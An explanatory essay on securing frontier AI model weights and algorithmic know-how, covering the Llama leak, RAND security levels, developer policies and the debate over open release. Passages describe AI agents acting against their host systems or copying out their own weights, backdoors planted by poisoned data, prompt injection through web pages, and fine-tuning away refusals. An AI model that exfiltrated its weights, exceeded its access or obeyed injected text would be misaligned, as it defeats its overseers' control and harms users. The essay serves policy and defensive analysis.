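# The security of AI model weights and algorithmic secrets, and what open release changes

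## What is protected, and what confidentiality, integrity and availability mean for AI

An artificial intelligence (AI) model of the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants is a very large file of numbers, called weights, produced by a long and expensive training process. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model and change it. Some developers keep their models closed, which means the weights stay on their own machines and those of a few hosting partners, and the public can use the model only through a website or a programming interface. Others make an open-weight release, publishing the weights for anyone to download. AI model security is about how developers protect the weights, and the know-how behind them, against theft, tampering and loss. It matters most for frontier models, those that match or exceed the most capable of their time, and whether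 to release the weights of these models is disputed. Publishing the weights permanently gives up their secrecy but makes some other kinds of protection easier.

### Weights and algorithmic insights

A neural network turns an input into an output by multiplying and adding numbers through many layers, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies and adds with. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them in small steps until the outputs fit a huge body of examples. The size of the file is the number of weights times the bytes each one takes up. The largest version of Meta's first Llama model had 65 billion weights, which at two bytes each makes 130 gigabytes, small enough for a portable drive. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), put frontier models in the terabytes and expected them to grow. Late in 2023 Jason Clinton, who ran information security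 at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told VentureBeat that protecting one terabyte-sized file took up almost half his time.

RAND counted the size of model weights as an advantage for the defender, since a large transfer is easier to notice and block. That advantage shrinks as connections get faster. A terabyte takes about 22 hours to transfer at 100 megabits per second, but about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second.

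RAND singled out the weights because they combine the results of many costly inputs in one object. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense and needs only chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the arrangement of layers that the weights fit into), which an expert may be able to infer from the file. RAND estimated the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, with a token averaging three quarters of a word. At that price, GPT-4's reported training cost would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These are 2024 figures, and both training and running costs have changed since, but the gap between the cost of making a model and the cost of running a copy is what makes the file worth stealing. The thief also escapes the provider's supervision,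 because filters, logs and account bans are part of the service around the model and are not in the file.

The other asset is know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to its study of weights, defines algorithmic insights as techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. It groups them by the stage at which a developer applies them. Some are used in the main training run, such as network designs, ways of cleaning data, and findings about how performance grows with scale. Some are used after it, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and further training steers it towards the answers they prefer. Others make a finished model cheaper to run or get better answers out of the same weights, for instance by having it write out intermediate steps. The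 definition excludes raw datasets, the weights themselves and techniques that everyone already knows.

Unlike a stolen model file, a stolen insight gives the thief nothing to run, but it can improve the models he trains later. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a spy who obtained RLHF before its inventors published it, and who could have used it to improve every language model his employer went on to train. They cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer one year behind in technique would need about 2.8 times the computing power for the same result, and a developer two years behind would need roughly eight times. The estimate covers all of the field's techniques, most of which became public anyway, and any single secret accounts for only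 part of the gain. Using a secret also requires chips, data and engineers, though a thief who lacks them can sell it to someone who has them.

Someone who steals the weights can also learn some of the insights behind them, because the file carries traces of the techniques that produced it, but stealing the insights does not provide the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore treat protecting insights as an addition to protecting weights, though they accept that a developer may reasonably protect the two to different standards on RAND's five-level scales.

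### Forms of access

Developers can give outsiders no access to a model, the complete recipe for it, or anything in between. A model in internal use serves only the developer's own staff, but its weights are still stored on networked machines that researchers use every day. A hosting company may also hold them. For example, OpenAI said in October 2023, in a statement quoted by VentureBeat, that it kept the weights of its unreleased models within OpenAI and its partner Microsoft.

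When the developer offers the model as a service, customers send in text and receive text, while the weights file stays with the developer. The developer sees every request and can filter it, log it, or close the account that sent it. Another developer can still reproduce some of the model's ability by training a model on its outputs (distillation).

Hosted fine-tuning also lets customers change a model's weights without possessing them. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new examples. The customer uploads the examples, and the developer trains a copy of the model on them and serves it back to that customer. With the right examples, this may remove some of the model's refusals. The developer can still inspect the examples and monitor how the altered copy behaves.

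An open-weight release gives others the weight file itself, so they can run the model where they like, examine its internals, fine-tune it for any purpose and pass it on. They usually do not get the training data or the full training code. When OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models, Fortune (2025) reported that the data and methods behind the company's most advanced models remained secret. Full open source is the only form of release that deliberately gives away the insights along with the weights. It adds the data, the code and an account of how the developer put them together, so that an outsider with enough chips could repeat the training and trace a behaviour back to the examples that caused it.

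The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses a coarser division in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), its taxonomy of attacks on AI, which lists two ways of making a model available: open weights and hosted access. According to the taxonomy, the choice helps determine whether an attacker has control of the model itself. This distinction matters most for security, but hosted fine-tuning fits it badly because the customer has some control of the model without possessing it.

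The subject first came to public attention through an attempt at a form of release between closed and open. In February 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced LLaMA (later written Llama) and offered the weights for download to researchers whose applications it approved. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* recorded that a link to the complete model appeared on the forum 4chan on 3 March, about a week after applications opened. The model then spread through file-sharing networks. A Meta spokesperson conceded to CyberScoop that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but defended the release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. Because so many outsiders held complete working copies, a single leak was enough to defeat the approval process.

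After the leak, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on 6 June 2023, asking what risk assessment had preceded the release, how many researchers had received the weights, and whether Meta had considered offering access through a programming interface or its own restricted environment (U.S. Senate, 2023). They also acknowledged an argument for open release, that having the full model allows research and testing that closed systems do not readily permit. RAND later cited the leak as a known case in which a developer had irreversibly lost control of one of the most capable models of its day, and considered a leak from the French developer Mistral arguably a second.

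### The three properties

Information security has long had three aims, which a patient's hospital record can illustrate. Confidentiality means that the neighbours cannot read the record. Integrity means that nobody has secretly changed the blood group. Availability means that a surgeon can open the record when needed. Each can fail on its own. A thief who photographs the record breaches its confidentiality but leaves it accurate and available, and a fire destroys it without revealing its contents.

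Banerjee, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, applies confidentiality, integrity and availability to AI. Confidentiality means preventing the exfiltration (unauthorised copying out) of weights, training data and proprietary algorithms. Integrity means that nobody has tampered with the model, its training data or the machines that train and serve it. Availability means dependable service with little downtime. Integrity changes most when applied to AI. An ordinary program follows written instructions that a reviewer can read, but a model learns its behaviour from examples. An attacker who slips poisoned examples into the training data can therefore plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger, without leaving an obvious mark in the finished file.

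IAPS's *AI Integrity* argues that market incentives protect availability and that confidentiality has at least RAND's work, while integrity has received little attention. Both RAND studies do deal almost entirely with theft and leakage. The claim about the market is right for outages, which cost a provider money within the hour. It is weaker for customers who depend on a particular version of a model, because the provider decides when to retire that version and may well have a commercial interest in doing so early.

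The table below shows how each of the three properties applies to four assets. The training pipeline is the data, code and machines that produce the weights. The running service is the servers, filters and logs through which people use the weights. Each cell describes one way the property can fail for a closed model and then, in italics, how an open-weight release affects that property.

| Asset | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
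|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | An intruder copies the file and runs the model without filters. *Gone* | An attacker inside the serving system swaps the file for a poisoned version. *Mixed* | The developer retires the model, and customers who built on it lose it. *Stronger* |
| Algorithmic insights | A researcher explains a training trick at a party. *Weaker* | A rival plants a flawed design, and the team builds on it. *Same* | The one engineer who understands a technique resigns. *Same* |
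| Training pipeline | A spy learns how the data filter works, and therefore what gets past it. *Nearly the same* | Someone seeds public websites with text that plants a backdoor in the next model. *Same* | A fault or an attack halts a training run for weeks. *Same* |
| Running service | Stored conversations leak, with customers' private data in them. *Stronger for people who run the model themselves* | Hidden instructions in a web page take over the model's answer. *Weaker* | An outage or an account ban cuts a customer off. *Stronger* |

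Most of these failures are plausible. Participants in RAND's workshop on insights gave the party as an example of where an idea as valuable as the transformer, the network design behind current language models, could leak. Banerjee cites a precedent for the flawed design from outside AI, the CIA operation that fed faulty nuclear weapon designs to Iran. The swapped file is also his example, and he points out that it bypasses every precaution taken with the training data.

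Open release is marked "mixed" for integrity because it lets users check their copies for tampering but also lets anyone distribute an altered model. Publication ends the confidentiality of the weights, and RAND concluded that there is then no value left in securing particular copies. That holds for theft, but someone who downloads a copy from a third party still wants to know that it matches the developer's original. They can check this with a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the whole file that changes if even one weight changes. The developer publishes the hash, and the downloader computes it again from their own copy and compares the two. Customers of a closed service cannot run this check because they don't have the file. Only the developer can, and Banerjee recommends that developers do it regularly on their own servers. However, an altered open model can be uploaded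 under a plausible name, and many users will not check the hash. A matching hash also cannot reveal anything that went wrong before publication.

An open-weight release hardly changes the security of the training pipeline because the data and code normally stay private. Outsiders can sometimes get a model to reproduce some of its training data, which is why one cell reads "nearly the same". Full open source would change that whole row and most of the row above it. The integrity of the service is marked "weaker" because attackers can practise on an open model on their own machines for as long as they like, without a provider monitoring them. Vassilev and colleagues warn that attackers who know a model's weights and architecture can mount stronger attacks than those who can only send it queries.

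Protection of the user's own data is the clearest gain in the table. Whatever a customer types into a hosted model goes to someone else's computer, whereas a hospital that runs an open model on its own machines doesn't have to send its patients' records anywhere. But a model measured in terabytes needs a room of expensive hardware, so many users of the largest open models will rent that hardware or use a third party's service, which again sends their data to another company. Running a model locally also protects the data only while the software around the model stays offline. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks in which text planted in a document or web page induces a model to pass on information from the user's session. A local model with internet access is as vulnerable to these attacks as a hosted one.

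### Where the properties conflict

A developer cannot maximise all three at once. The sharpest conflict is between keeping weights secret and letting anybody use them. Encryption protects weights well on a disk, but to produce an answer, a server has to load them into its chips' working memory, and ordinary chips can only calculate with the decrypted numbers. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* identifies this need for online availability as what sets weights apart from other valuable software. A company can lock away its source code and ship only the finished product, but it has to use the weights themselves to answer each request. A popular model runs on many servers, possibly in several companies' data centres, and someone might copy the weights from any of them. RAND likewise treated the online requirement as a hard limit on how far a commercial developer can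 isolate its models.

Developers can reduce the conflict by putting the weights behind an interface that returns answers and blocks bulk copying, since most staff and programs that use a model never need to read the whole file. Special hardware can go further and keep data encrypted everywhere outside a sealed area of the chip. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than twenty leaders from industry, government and civil society what the field needs most. Protecting weights and other components inside such hardware ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-resistant module built specially for weights ranked eighth. These rankings are expert opinions about what is worth building, but the prominence of both items among work still to be done suggests that protecting weights while they are in use remains an unsolved problem in practice.

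Secrecy also reduces availability for the developer's own staff. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying its advanced*, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI responded to suspected copying by a Chinese competitor with biometric access controls, project-by-project clearance for employees, and a rule that internal systems stay offline unless someone approves a connection. Each measure leaves fewer ways for secrets to get out, but also makes it slightly harder for employees to reach their colleagues' results. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge this trade-off to be harsher for insights than for weights, because insights are found in conversations and documents, and protecting them means restricting ordinary work.

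Confidentiality also makes integrity harder to check. If no outsider may hold the weights, no outsider can examine them for tampering, and customers have to take the developer's word. Nicolas Patry, an engineer at Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, gave VentureBeat the open-source community's view that security relying on obscurity is poor security, and that openness is safer because anyone can look. This principle has a good record in ordinary software but carries over only partly to models. Source code is written for people to read, whereas a weight file contains billions of numbers, and hidden behaviour may not show up in any single one of them. Open weights do let outsiders run any test they can devise, including tests on the model's inner workings, without asking permission, though access alone doesn't determine how much those tests can find.

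Checking a model also takes time, during which nobody can use it. Banerjee describes one thorough check for backdoors. If a developer can guarantee that nobody has altered its record of the training data, it can run the entire dataset through the finished model and watch for misbehaviour, which would expose both the backdoor and its trigger. He doubts that companies would do this by default, because it takes a lot of computing and the guarantee is hard to get. Developers can check for cruder attacks with less computing, for example by comparing the model's error rate with the values logged during training, but he would not be surprised if those in a hurry skipped these checks as well.

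### Harms outside the three properties

The three properties describe the condition of an asset and do not cover how people use an asset in good condition. A fraudster who uses a valid account to get a model to write convincing scam letters has not stolen or altered anything, or interrupted anyone's service. NIST's taxonomy therefore adds a fourth attacker goal for generative AI, misuse enablement, alongside breaches of availability, integrity and privacy (its heading for confidentiality). Vassilev and colleagues define misuse enablement as deliberately getting around the technical restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its use, such as refusals trained into the model.

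That definition assumes an owner who sets restrictions. It fits a closed service, where the provider sets limits that a clever prompt may defeat. It fits less well when someone has downloaded the model, because that user controls the copy and can remove the refusals from it. And if the developer built in few restrictions, there is little to get around. The senators' complaint about the first Llama concerned this kind of model. They wrote that ChatGPT refused a request for a note in which a supposed son in trouble begs for money, while LLaMA produced it.

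Misuse also changes who bears the harm. Heather Frase, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told VentureBeat that flaws in traditional open-source software, such as an operating system, mostly hurt the people who chose to install it. With open weights, the likely victims are people whom a user targets, for instance through impersonation with faked images or voices. Classic information security protects owners and users, but these victims are neither, and a model can harm them even when its confidentiality, integrity and availability are intact. Confidentiality still matters for preventing misuse because a provider's safeguards, its filters and bans, constrain users only as long as they cannot get the weights elsewhere.

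The other gap is that conventional security assumes the asset is passive while people try to steal or damage it. Current models increasingly work as agents that run programs, use credentials and take long sequences of steps with little supervision, often inside their developer's own network. Gekker and colleagues list AI agents that act against the systems hosting them as a risk that older security methods may not contain, and the leaders they consulted ranked the study of such attacks fifth among the most cost-effective projects available. If an agent copied its own weights to an outside server, it would breach confidentiality, and the model would be both the attacker and the stolen asset.

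A breach of integrity causes some harmful model behavior, for example when an attacker has trained a model to secretly serve his interests. But a developer can also produce a badly behaved model by accident, even when training goes to plan. Because no one tampered with that model, its hash matches, its data matches the records, and a complete integrity audit would find nothing wrong.

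## The case for keeping frontier weights closed

The case for secrecy is that someone who steals the weights can run the model without the provider's filters, logs and account bans. Anthropic and RAND's study of model weights both make similar arguments about frontier models.

### From safeguards to security

The argument begins with abilities that a developer doesn't want to give to everyone. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it was worried that the model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company said it had not established that Opus 4 could do this but could not rule it out, so it switched on stricter protections, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), as a precaution. The evidence has remained unclear. Anthropic (2026) later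 wrote that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. But the tests could not show that the risk was high, and the result of an extensive laboratory trial was also ambiguous.

The main ASL-3 protections against misuse operate outside the model, though trained refusals are part of its weights. Separate language models, called classifiers, check inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of content, at first only content about biological weapons. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable requests. Slower programs review conversations afterwards. The company also pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past the protections. When it learns of one, it uses a language model to write many variants of the attack and trains the classifiers to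 block them. It expects this process to take days or weeks. Vetted customers can get exemptions from some of the blocking.

All of this works only if traffic passes through servers that the developer or its partners control. Trained refusals remain in the released weights, but anyone who has the weights can remove them by fine-tuning. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required safeguards to pass tests by experts trying to extract dangerous help, and Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that passing might be difficult or impossible if the weights were released.

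Theft is also worse than a jailbreak because the developer cannot repair it. After a jailbreak, Anthropic can retrain its classifiers and give every user of the service the improved version the same day, but it cannot update a stolen copy. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), Rodriguez asked Nevo, who directs RAND's Meselson Center and led the work on weights, whether newer models would soon make a stolen one worthless. He answered that this might be so for economic competition, but that it didn't reassure him about misuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer has built a better one. He is right that the stolen model keeps its abilities, but the theft adds less harm once anyone can download a model with the same abilities.

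The safety of a closed model therefore depends on the security of its weights. A developer may truthfully report that its service blocks nearly every dangerous request, but that protection holds only while nobody else has a copy of the weights.

### An invented example

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how much can depend on this condition. Suppose the safeguards stop a share *s* of harmful use, and the chance that someone steals and publishes the weights in a given year is *p*. Assume for simplicity that any theft happens at the start of the year and that nothing stops harmful use afterwards. The expected share stopped is then *s* × (1 − *p*). If *s* is 99% and *p* is 10%, the expected share is 89.1%.

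The table compares two ways of improving on this. The last column covers the case where a state steals the weights, keeps them to itself, and accounts for 1% of all harmful use.

| | Safeguards stop | Chance of theft | Expected share stopped if the thief publishes | Expected share stopped if a state keeps the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 99% | 10% | 89.10% | 98.90% |
| Better safeguards | 99.9% | 10% | 89.91% | 99.80% |
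| Better security | 99% | 5% | 94.05% | 98.95% |

If the thief publishes the weights, cutting safeguard failures to a tenth raises the share of harmful use blocked by 0.81 percentage points, while halving the chance of theft raises it by 4.95. Theft accounts for 10 points of the 10.9% of harmful use that initially gets through, and safeguard failures account for only 0.9. Perfect safeguards would raise the share blocked to just 90%, a gain the developer could match by lowering the chance of theft from 10% to about 9.1%. The risk also accumulates, because publication is permanent. With a 10% chance of theft each year, the chance that the weights are still secret after five years is 59%.

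The ranking depends on the invented 10% chance of theft. If the chance were 1%, better safeguards would add 0.89 points, while halving the chance of theft would add only 0.50. A real developer has to guess *p*. In May 2025, Anthropic wrote that large numbers of people were more likely to gain access to an unguarded model through a universal jailbreak, one that works reliably across many requests, than through stolen weights. One can therefore accept the whole argument and still think that additional money should be spent on classifiers rather than on preventing theft.

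If a state steals the weights and keeps them to itself, everyone else still has to use the guarded service. The expected share of harmful use stopped is then *s* × (1 − *pq*), where *q* is the state's share of harmful use. With *q* at 1%, better safeguards add 0.90 percentage points and better security adds only 0.05. But a state's share of requests is a poor measure of the harm it might do. If *q* is instead its share of possible *harm*, halving the chance of theft becomes the better choice again once *q* passes about 18%. For weapons of mass destruction or attacks on power grids, a hostile state's share could well be above that. The state could also lose its copy, since the secret now depends on the security of two organisations.

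### Theft and national advantage

People concerned with rivalry between states think a stolen model does damage even if nobody misuses it in the sense above. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article from the first half of 2025, cites experts who put Chinese AI seven to ten months behind American AI. On this view, the United States can keep or widen its lead through investment and export controls on chips, but a single theft could erase that lead. The article adds that a thief short of chips could partly offset the export controls by distilling the stolen model into smaller, cheaper ones. It also warns of sabotage, such as a backdoor in a model that the American military later uses.

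Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that a stolen model might put an attacker years ahead of where it would otherwise be. That estimate fits a country far behind the frontier, but a rival seven to ten months behind would save only about that much time by stealing the best released model, and the original developer would have advanced further by then. The gain lasts longer only if the stolen model helps to build the next one. This is why the article's main concern is models that automate AI research and models that developers haven't released at all.

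The national-security argument applies to more models than the argument from safeguards, since it would keep a capable model secret even if the model had no dangerous abilities. It also assumes that an American lead is worth protecting, which readers in other countries may not accept. It counts against open release as well as theft, because a rival can use an openly released model without stealing it. According to the article, the Chinese military already uses American open-source models.

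### Unreleased models

A developer's most capable model is often one that nobody outside has heard of. An essay from 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, argues that developers should protect these internal models more strictly than the ones they sell. It lists several kinds:

- infrastructure models, which do internal work such as AI research or watching other models for bad behaviour;
- "helpful-only" models, from which the developer has left out the refusals so that staff can test what the model is able to do;
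- "model organisms", which researchers deliberately train to deceive, cheat or hide their abilities, in order to study those faults;
- permissive versions for specialists, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Cyber, which it fine-tuned for extra hacking ability and offers to vetted defenders;
- versions that a developer fine-tunes on dangerous data, such as biological data, to learn the worst that a model could do after release.

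The essay measures protection on RAND's scales, which rank attackers from OC1 to OC5 and defences from SL1 to SL5. Each defence level is meant to stop attackers of the same number. SL3 should stop cybercrime gangs and insiders, SL4 most standard operations by leading cyber powers, and SL5 most of their top-priority operations. The essay puts today's leading developers at about SL3. It proposes that developers should, by default, protect any internal model riskier than their best public one against OC4 or stronger attackers. They would first need a full inventory of their internal models and an automatic way to decide which to examine closely. Some derivatives never go through a safety evaluation because nobody plans to release them.

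The worked example gives a further reason to start here. When no outsider can use a model, there is no public traffic for a classifier to filter, so nearly all the risk of misuse by outsiders comes from theft. If a thief can strip the refusals from a stolen public model, stealing a helpful-only version saves him some work but gives him little that is new. An internal model's extra ability and access are stronger reasons for concern. Some internal models can reach the systems that train and run other models, and the essay counts the model itself among the possible thieves.

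Strictly protecting a few models should also be less burdensome than protecting everything that way, and it lets the developer see how the rules affect daily work before extending them. The essay discusses this burden at length and recommends that companies regularly survey their staff about working under tighter security, on the grounds that companies will ignore proposals that make the work unbearable. But researchers use internal models to speed up their research, so they may resent the isolation of those models most.

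### What developers and lawmakers require

Anthropic has published the most detailed commitments on weight security and has also changed them the most. Under version 2.2 of its policy, the ASL-3 security standard was meant to make the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It covered activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees, and state programmes that attack widely without singling out Anthropic. It excluded state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, along with roughly ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can develop new attacks from unreported flaws. Anthropic reasoned that a model at this level would not add meaningfully to the harm such attackers could already do. This is plausible for a thief who uses the weights himself, but it doesn't cover one who publishes them, because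 the harm then depends on who downloads them.

Version 2.2 also narrowed the cover against insiders. It had previously left out only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. From May 2025 the standard excluded every employee who had access to the systems that process the weights, or who could request it. It therefore covered the staff who would find theft hard and left out those who would find it easy. Nevo did a sum for Rodriguez and Harris that shows why this matters. If 50 people can read the weights and each is 98% certain not to steal them, the chance that none of them does is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%. The sum assumes that each can act alone. One of the controls that Anthropic had listed among its plans in October 2024 was to require several people to approve access to weights, which goes straight at that assumption. (The same list included planting fake model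 weights as bait for intruders.)

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, if a model needed ASL-3 security and didn't have it, the company would stop training equally or more capable models until that model was secured. If no interim measure was good enough, it would delete the model's weights. For a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress, the policy required at least ASL-4 security, meaning protection against theft by states.

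Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it recommends for the whole industry. The table compares the May 2025 requirements with those in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July. The rows match only roughly because Anthropic reworded its descriptions of the abilities.

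| What the model can do | Weight security required in May 2025 | Version 3.4: the company's own plan | Version 3.4: recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known weapons | ASL-3 | Keep or improve ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Stand in for scarce experts in designing new weapons | ASL-4 expected, details to follow | At least ASL-3 protections, for more kinds of use | Roughly SL4 |
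| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | At least ASL-4, against states | Research projects on extreme security, and close monitoring of all internal development | Roughly SL4, with a strong argument that even leading states will gain little from theft |

The bottom row changed most. Anthropic once made protection against states a condition for itself, and now thinks every developer should have it. It said that one company might be unable to reach the higher levels alone, citing RAND's finding that SL5 is not currently possible and will probably need help from national security agencies. It also argued that if careful developers paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace. The first reason is weaker than it looks, because the old policy's ASL-4 did not clearly require SL5. The second is a reason not to pause alone, whatever the level.

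Anthropic's duty to pause has also narrowed. The company will delay development if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone in building a model that can automate AI research, or if all its competitors at that level have strong protections and it doesn't. It may still choose to pause in other cases. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reads the change as leaving almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models, since Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one. That criticism is fair for the higher capability levels, where little now binds the company to a particular level of security, but it applies less well to the lowest, where Anthropic still commits to keeping protections at least as rigorous as its current ones.

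Even the security levels in the industry column may be too low. A comment under *The Checklist*, a LessWrong post about what success in AI safety would involve, argued that AI systems able to speed up AI research more than fivefold need SL5 security or better, because the most capable states will try to steal them. Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 at that point, adjusted to the strongest likely attackers. It would exclude from those attackers any actor bound by a credible safety regime, on the grounds that such actors need not be treated as threats to one another's weights.

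As of October 2026, Anthropic's safety roadmap included the nearer-term goal of completing a strong majority of a list of security improvements by July 2027. The company had built a prototype of a sealed-off research environment, mainly to learn how much it would slow the work. In May it had said it was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, when powerful AI may arrive. Anthropic also says in the roadmap that it cannot promise any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

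OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as quoted in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, requires additional safety and security controls during development for any model that has reached "Critical" capability in a risk area OpenAI tracks, or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it. This applies whether or not OpenAI ever releases the model. The essay praises the rule as a rare acceptance that internal models can need more security than public ones. It also finds two gaps. OpenAI may never evaluate some internal models and so never discover that they are Critical, and a model can be more dangerous than the best public one without clearly reaching that level. The quoted rule doesn't specify which attackers the controls should protect against, and the essay found the details of the extra measures vague or missing.

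Lawmakers have mostly required developers to write such policies down. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders. It sets no level of security, so the developer decides how strong an attacker to prepare for. The European Union's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, goes a little further. Signatories must say which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. They must include other attackers only if they expect them, so whether to include states is open to dispute.

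### Secrecy and power

Keeping weights secret also leaves a handful of companies in charge of a technology that many people may come to depend on. They decide who can use it, what it refuses and when it changes, and nobody outside can examine the weights to check the companies' claims about the model. Better security makes this worse, because the controls that keep out thieves also keep out critics, and limits on who may know what reduce the number of employees who could notice that something is wrong. As a small example, Anthropic used to promise in its policy that all staff with regular clearance would get fully unredacted versions of its risk reports. Since July 2026 it has promised them to at least 200 employees instead, because some of the information is too sensitive to spread further in a growing company. Other staff get a version with minimal redactions.

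Defenders of closed weights can reply that a state that steals a model and keeps it doesn't spread this power. It joins the few who hold it, with less supervision than before. A thief who publishes the model does spread the power, but dangerous users get it along with everyone else. Anthropic's approach to scrutiny is to let chosen outsiders see the reasoning while the weights stay closed. It publishes risk reports every three to six months and has set rules for outside reviewers, who would see nearly unredacted reports, have no financial interest in the company, and be free to publish their criticisms. They would also judge whether the redactions were justified.

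The reply on theft is sound, but it defends secrecy only against a worse alternative and doesn't make a company answerable to anyone. The reply on scrutiny depends on how much outsiders see, and for now Anthropic has promised less than the description suggests. The company must hold an outside review only when both a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public report leaves out something important, or when the company's own trust, a body meant to represent the public benefit, asks for one. The company picks the reviewers, with the trust's approval, and they examine a report that the company wrote.

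One measure would limit the power of a company's leaders more directly. In its policy, Anthropic recommends that once models can automate AI research, the industry should have controls that stop even the most privileged insiders, including the chief executive, from bypassing the rules on how they use those models. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following its industry recommendations alone.

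## The case for releasing weights

Much of the case for open release is about security. Supporters think people are safer with models that anyone can examine and run than with models that only their developers can inspect. They also worry about a few companies controlling AI.

The most widely supported recent version of this case is an open letter of 24 July 2026, which Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia published the first version, which was signed by 25 organisations, including Meta, Hugging Face, IBM, the Linux Foundation and the security company CrowdStrike. By 3 August Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories. The new ones included OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which all sell access to closed models, but Anthropic is on neither list.

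Developers of closed models could sign the letter without contradicting themselves, because it does not call for anyone to publish their best model. It recommends cheap, specialised open models for everyday work and "reserving frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems". The letter opposes a ban, and Semafor's *Tech leaders back open-source AI* (2026) describes it as an attempt to head off government restrictions while the White House debated how to respond to advanced Chinese models, many of them open. *Sovereign by necessity?*, a draft paper from the University of Surrey (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), notes that two leading closed developers, which it identifies as OpenAI and Anthropic, were arguing the opposite in Washington that same week. OpenAI's signature is therefore weak evidence that it accepts the letter's security arguments. Other signatories have commercial reasons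 to favour open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Hugging Face hosts them.

Most of the arguments are older than the letter. Mark Zuckerberg made them in July 2024 in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, which he published alongside Llama 3.1, a model whose largest version has 405 billion weights. He compared AI to operating systems, where the open system Linux had overtaken the closed versions of Unix that big companies had built. He expected open models to be safer because more people could examine them. He also said that organisations wanted to keep their data to themselves and avoid depending on one supplier, and that rivals would steal closed models anyway. He acknowledged that openness suited Meta, which did not make its money by selling access to models and so lost little by giving them away.

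### Kerckhoffs's principle

Part of the case comes from an old rule of cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures everything but the key. A cipher's design tends to leak because many people have to know it, and replacing it is slow, but the owner of a key can change it in minutes. Cryptographers therefore publish their designs and let others attack them for years before anyone relies on them. The July 2026 letter appeals to this tradition when it says open-source software has shown that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity".

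If we apply Kerckhoffs's rule to AI, the weights of a closed service serve as the key, because the provider's filters constrain only people who don't have the weights. Kerckhoffs had no objection to secret keys, but weights make a very bad one. The owner of a leaked key can issue a new one so that the old one opens nothing further, whereas replacing leaked weights takes another training run and the leaked copy still works as well as before.

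Publishing the weights doesn't satisfy the principle either. A published cipher still protects messages because its users keep their keys secret, but a published model has no equivalent secret, and its users can remove its trained refusals. The principle is a good objection to a filter that works only until somebody learns which phrases it looks for. A developer can answer it by publishing the filter's design and inviting attacks on it while keeping the weights secret.

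### Inspection and the comparison with software

The argument that open weights allow inspection is stronger. The signatories write that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, whereas a broad community can examine open models, find their weaknesses and develop safeguards. Unlike most customers of a service, someone with the weights can record the numbers passing between the layers while the model answers, switch off parts of it to see what changes, or fine-tune it to find out the worst it could do. They can also attack it repeatedly without a provider closing their account. Because their copy never changes, another laboratory can repeat the experiment years later, whereas a provider might have retired a closed model by then.

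Openness may not bring the same benefits to models as it did to software. Open source lets an inspector read the instructions that programmers wrote, while an open-weight release gives them the result of a training process that normally stays private.

| | Open-source software | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| What an inspector examines | Instructions that people wrote for other people to read | Billions of numbers, whose effects researchers mostly discover by testing |
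| Tracing a fault | Often to one line, and to the person who added it | To a behaviour, sometimes to part of the network, rarely to the training examples behind it |
| Repairing it | Change the line and test the program again | Train the model further, which may change other behaviour too |
| Delivering the repair | Often an automatic update | A new file, which every user has to choose to install |

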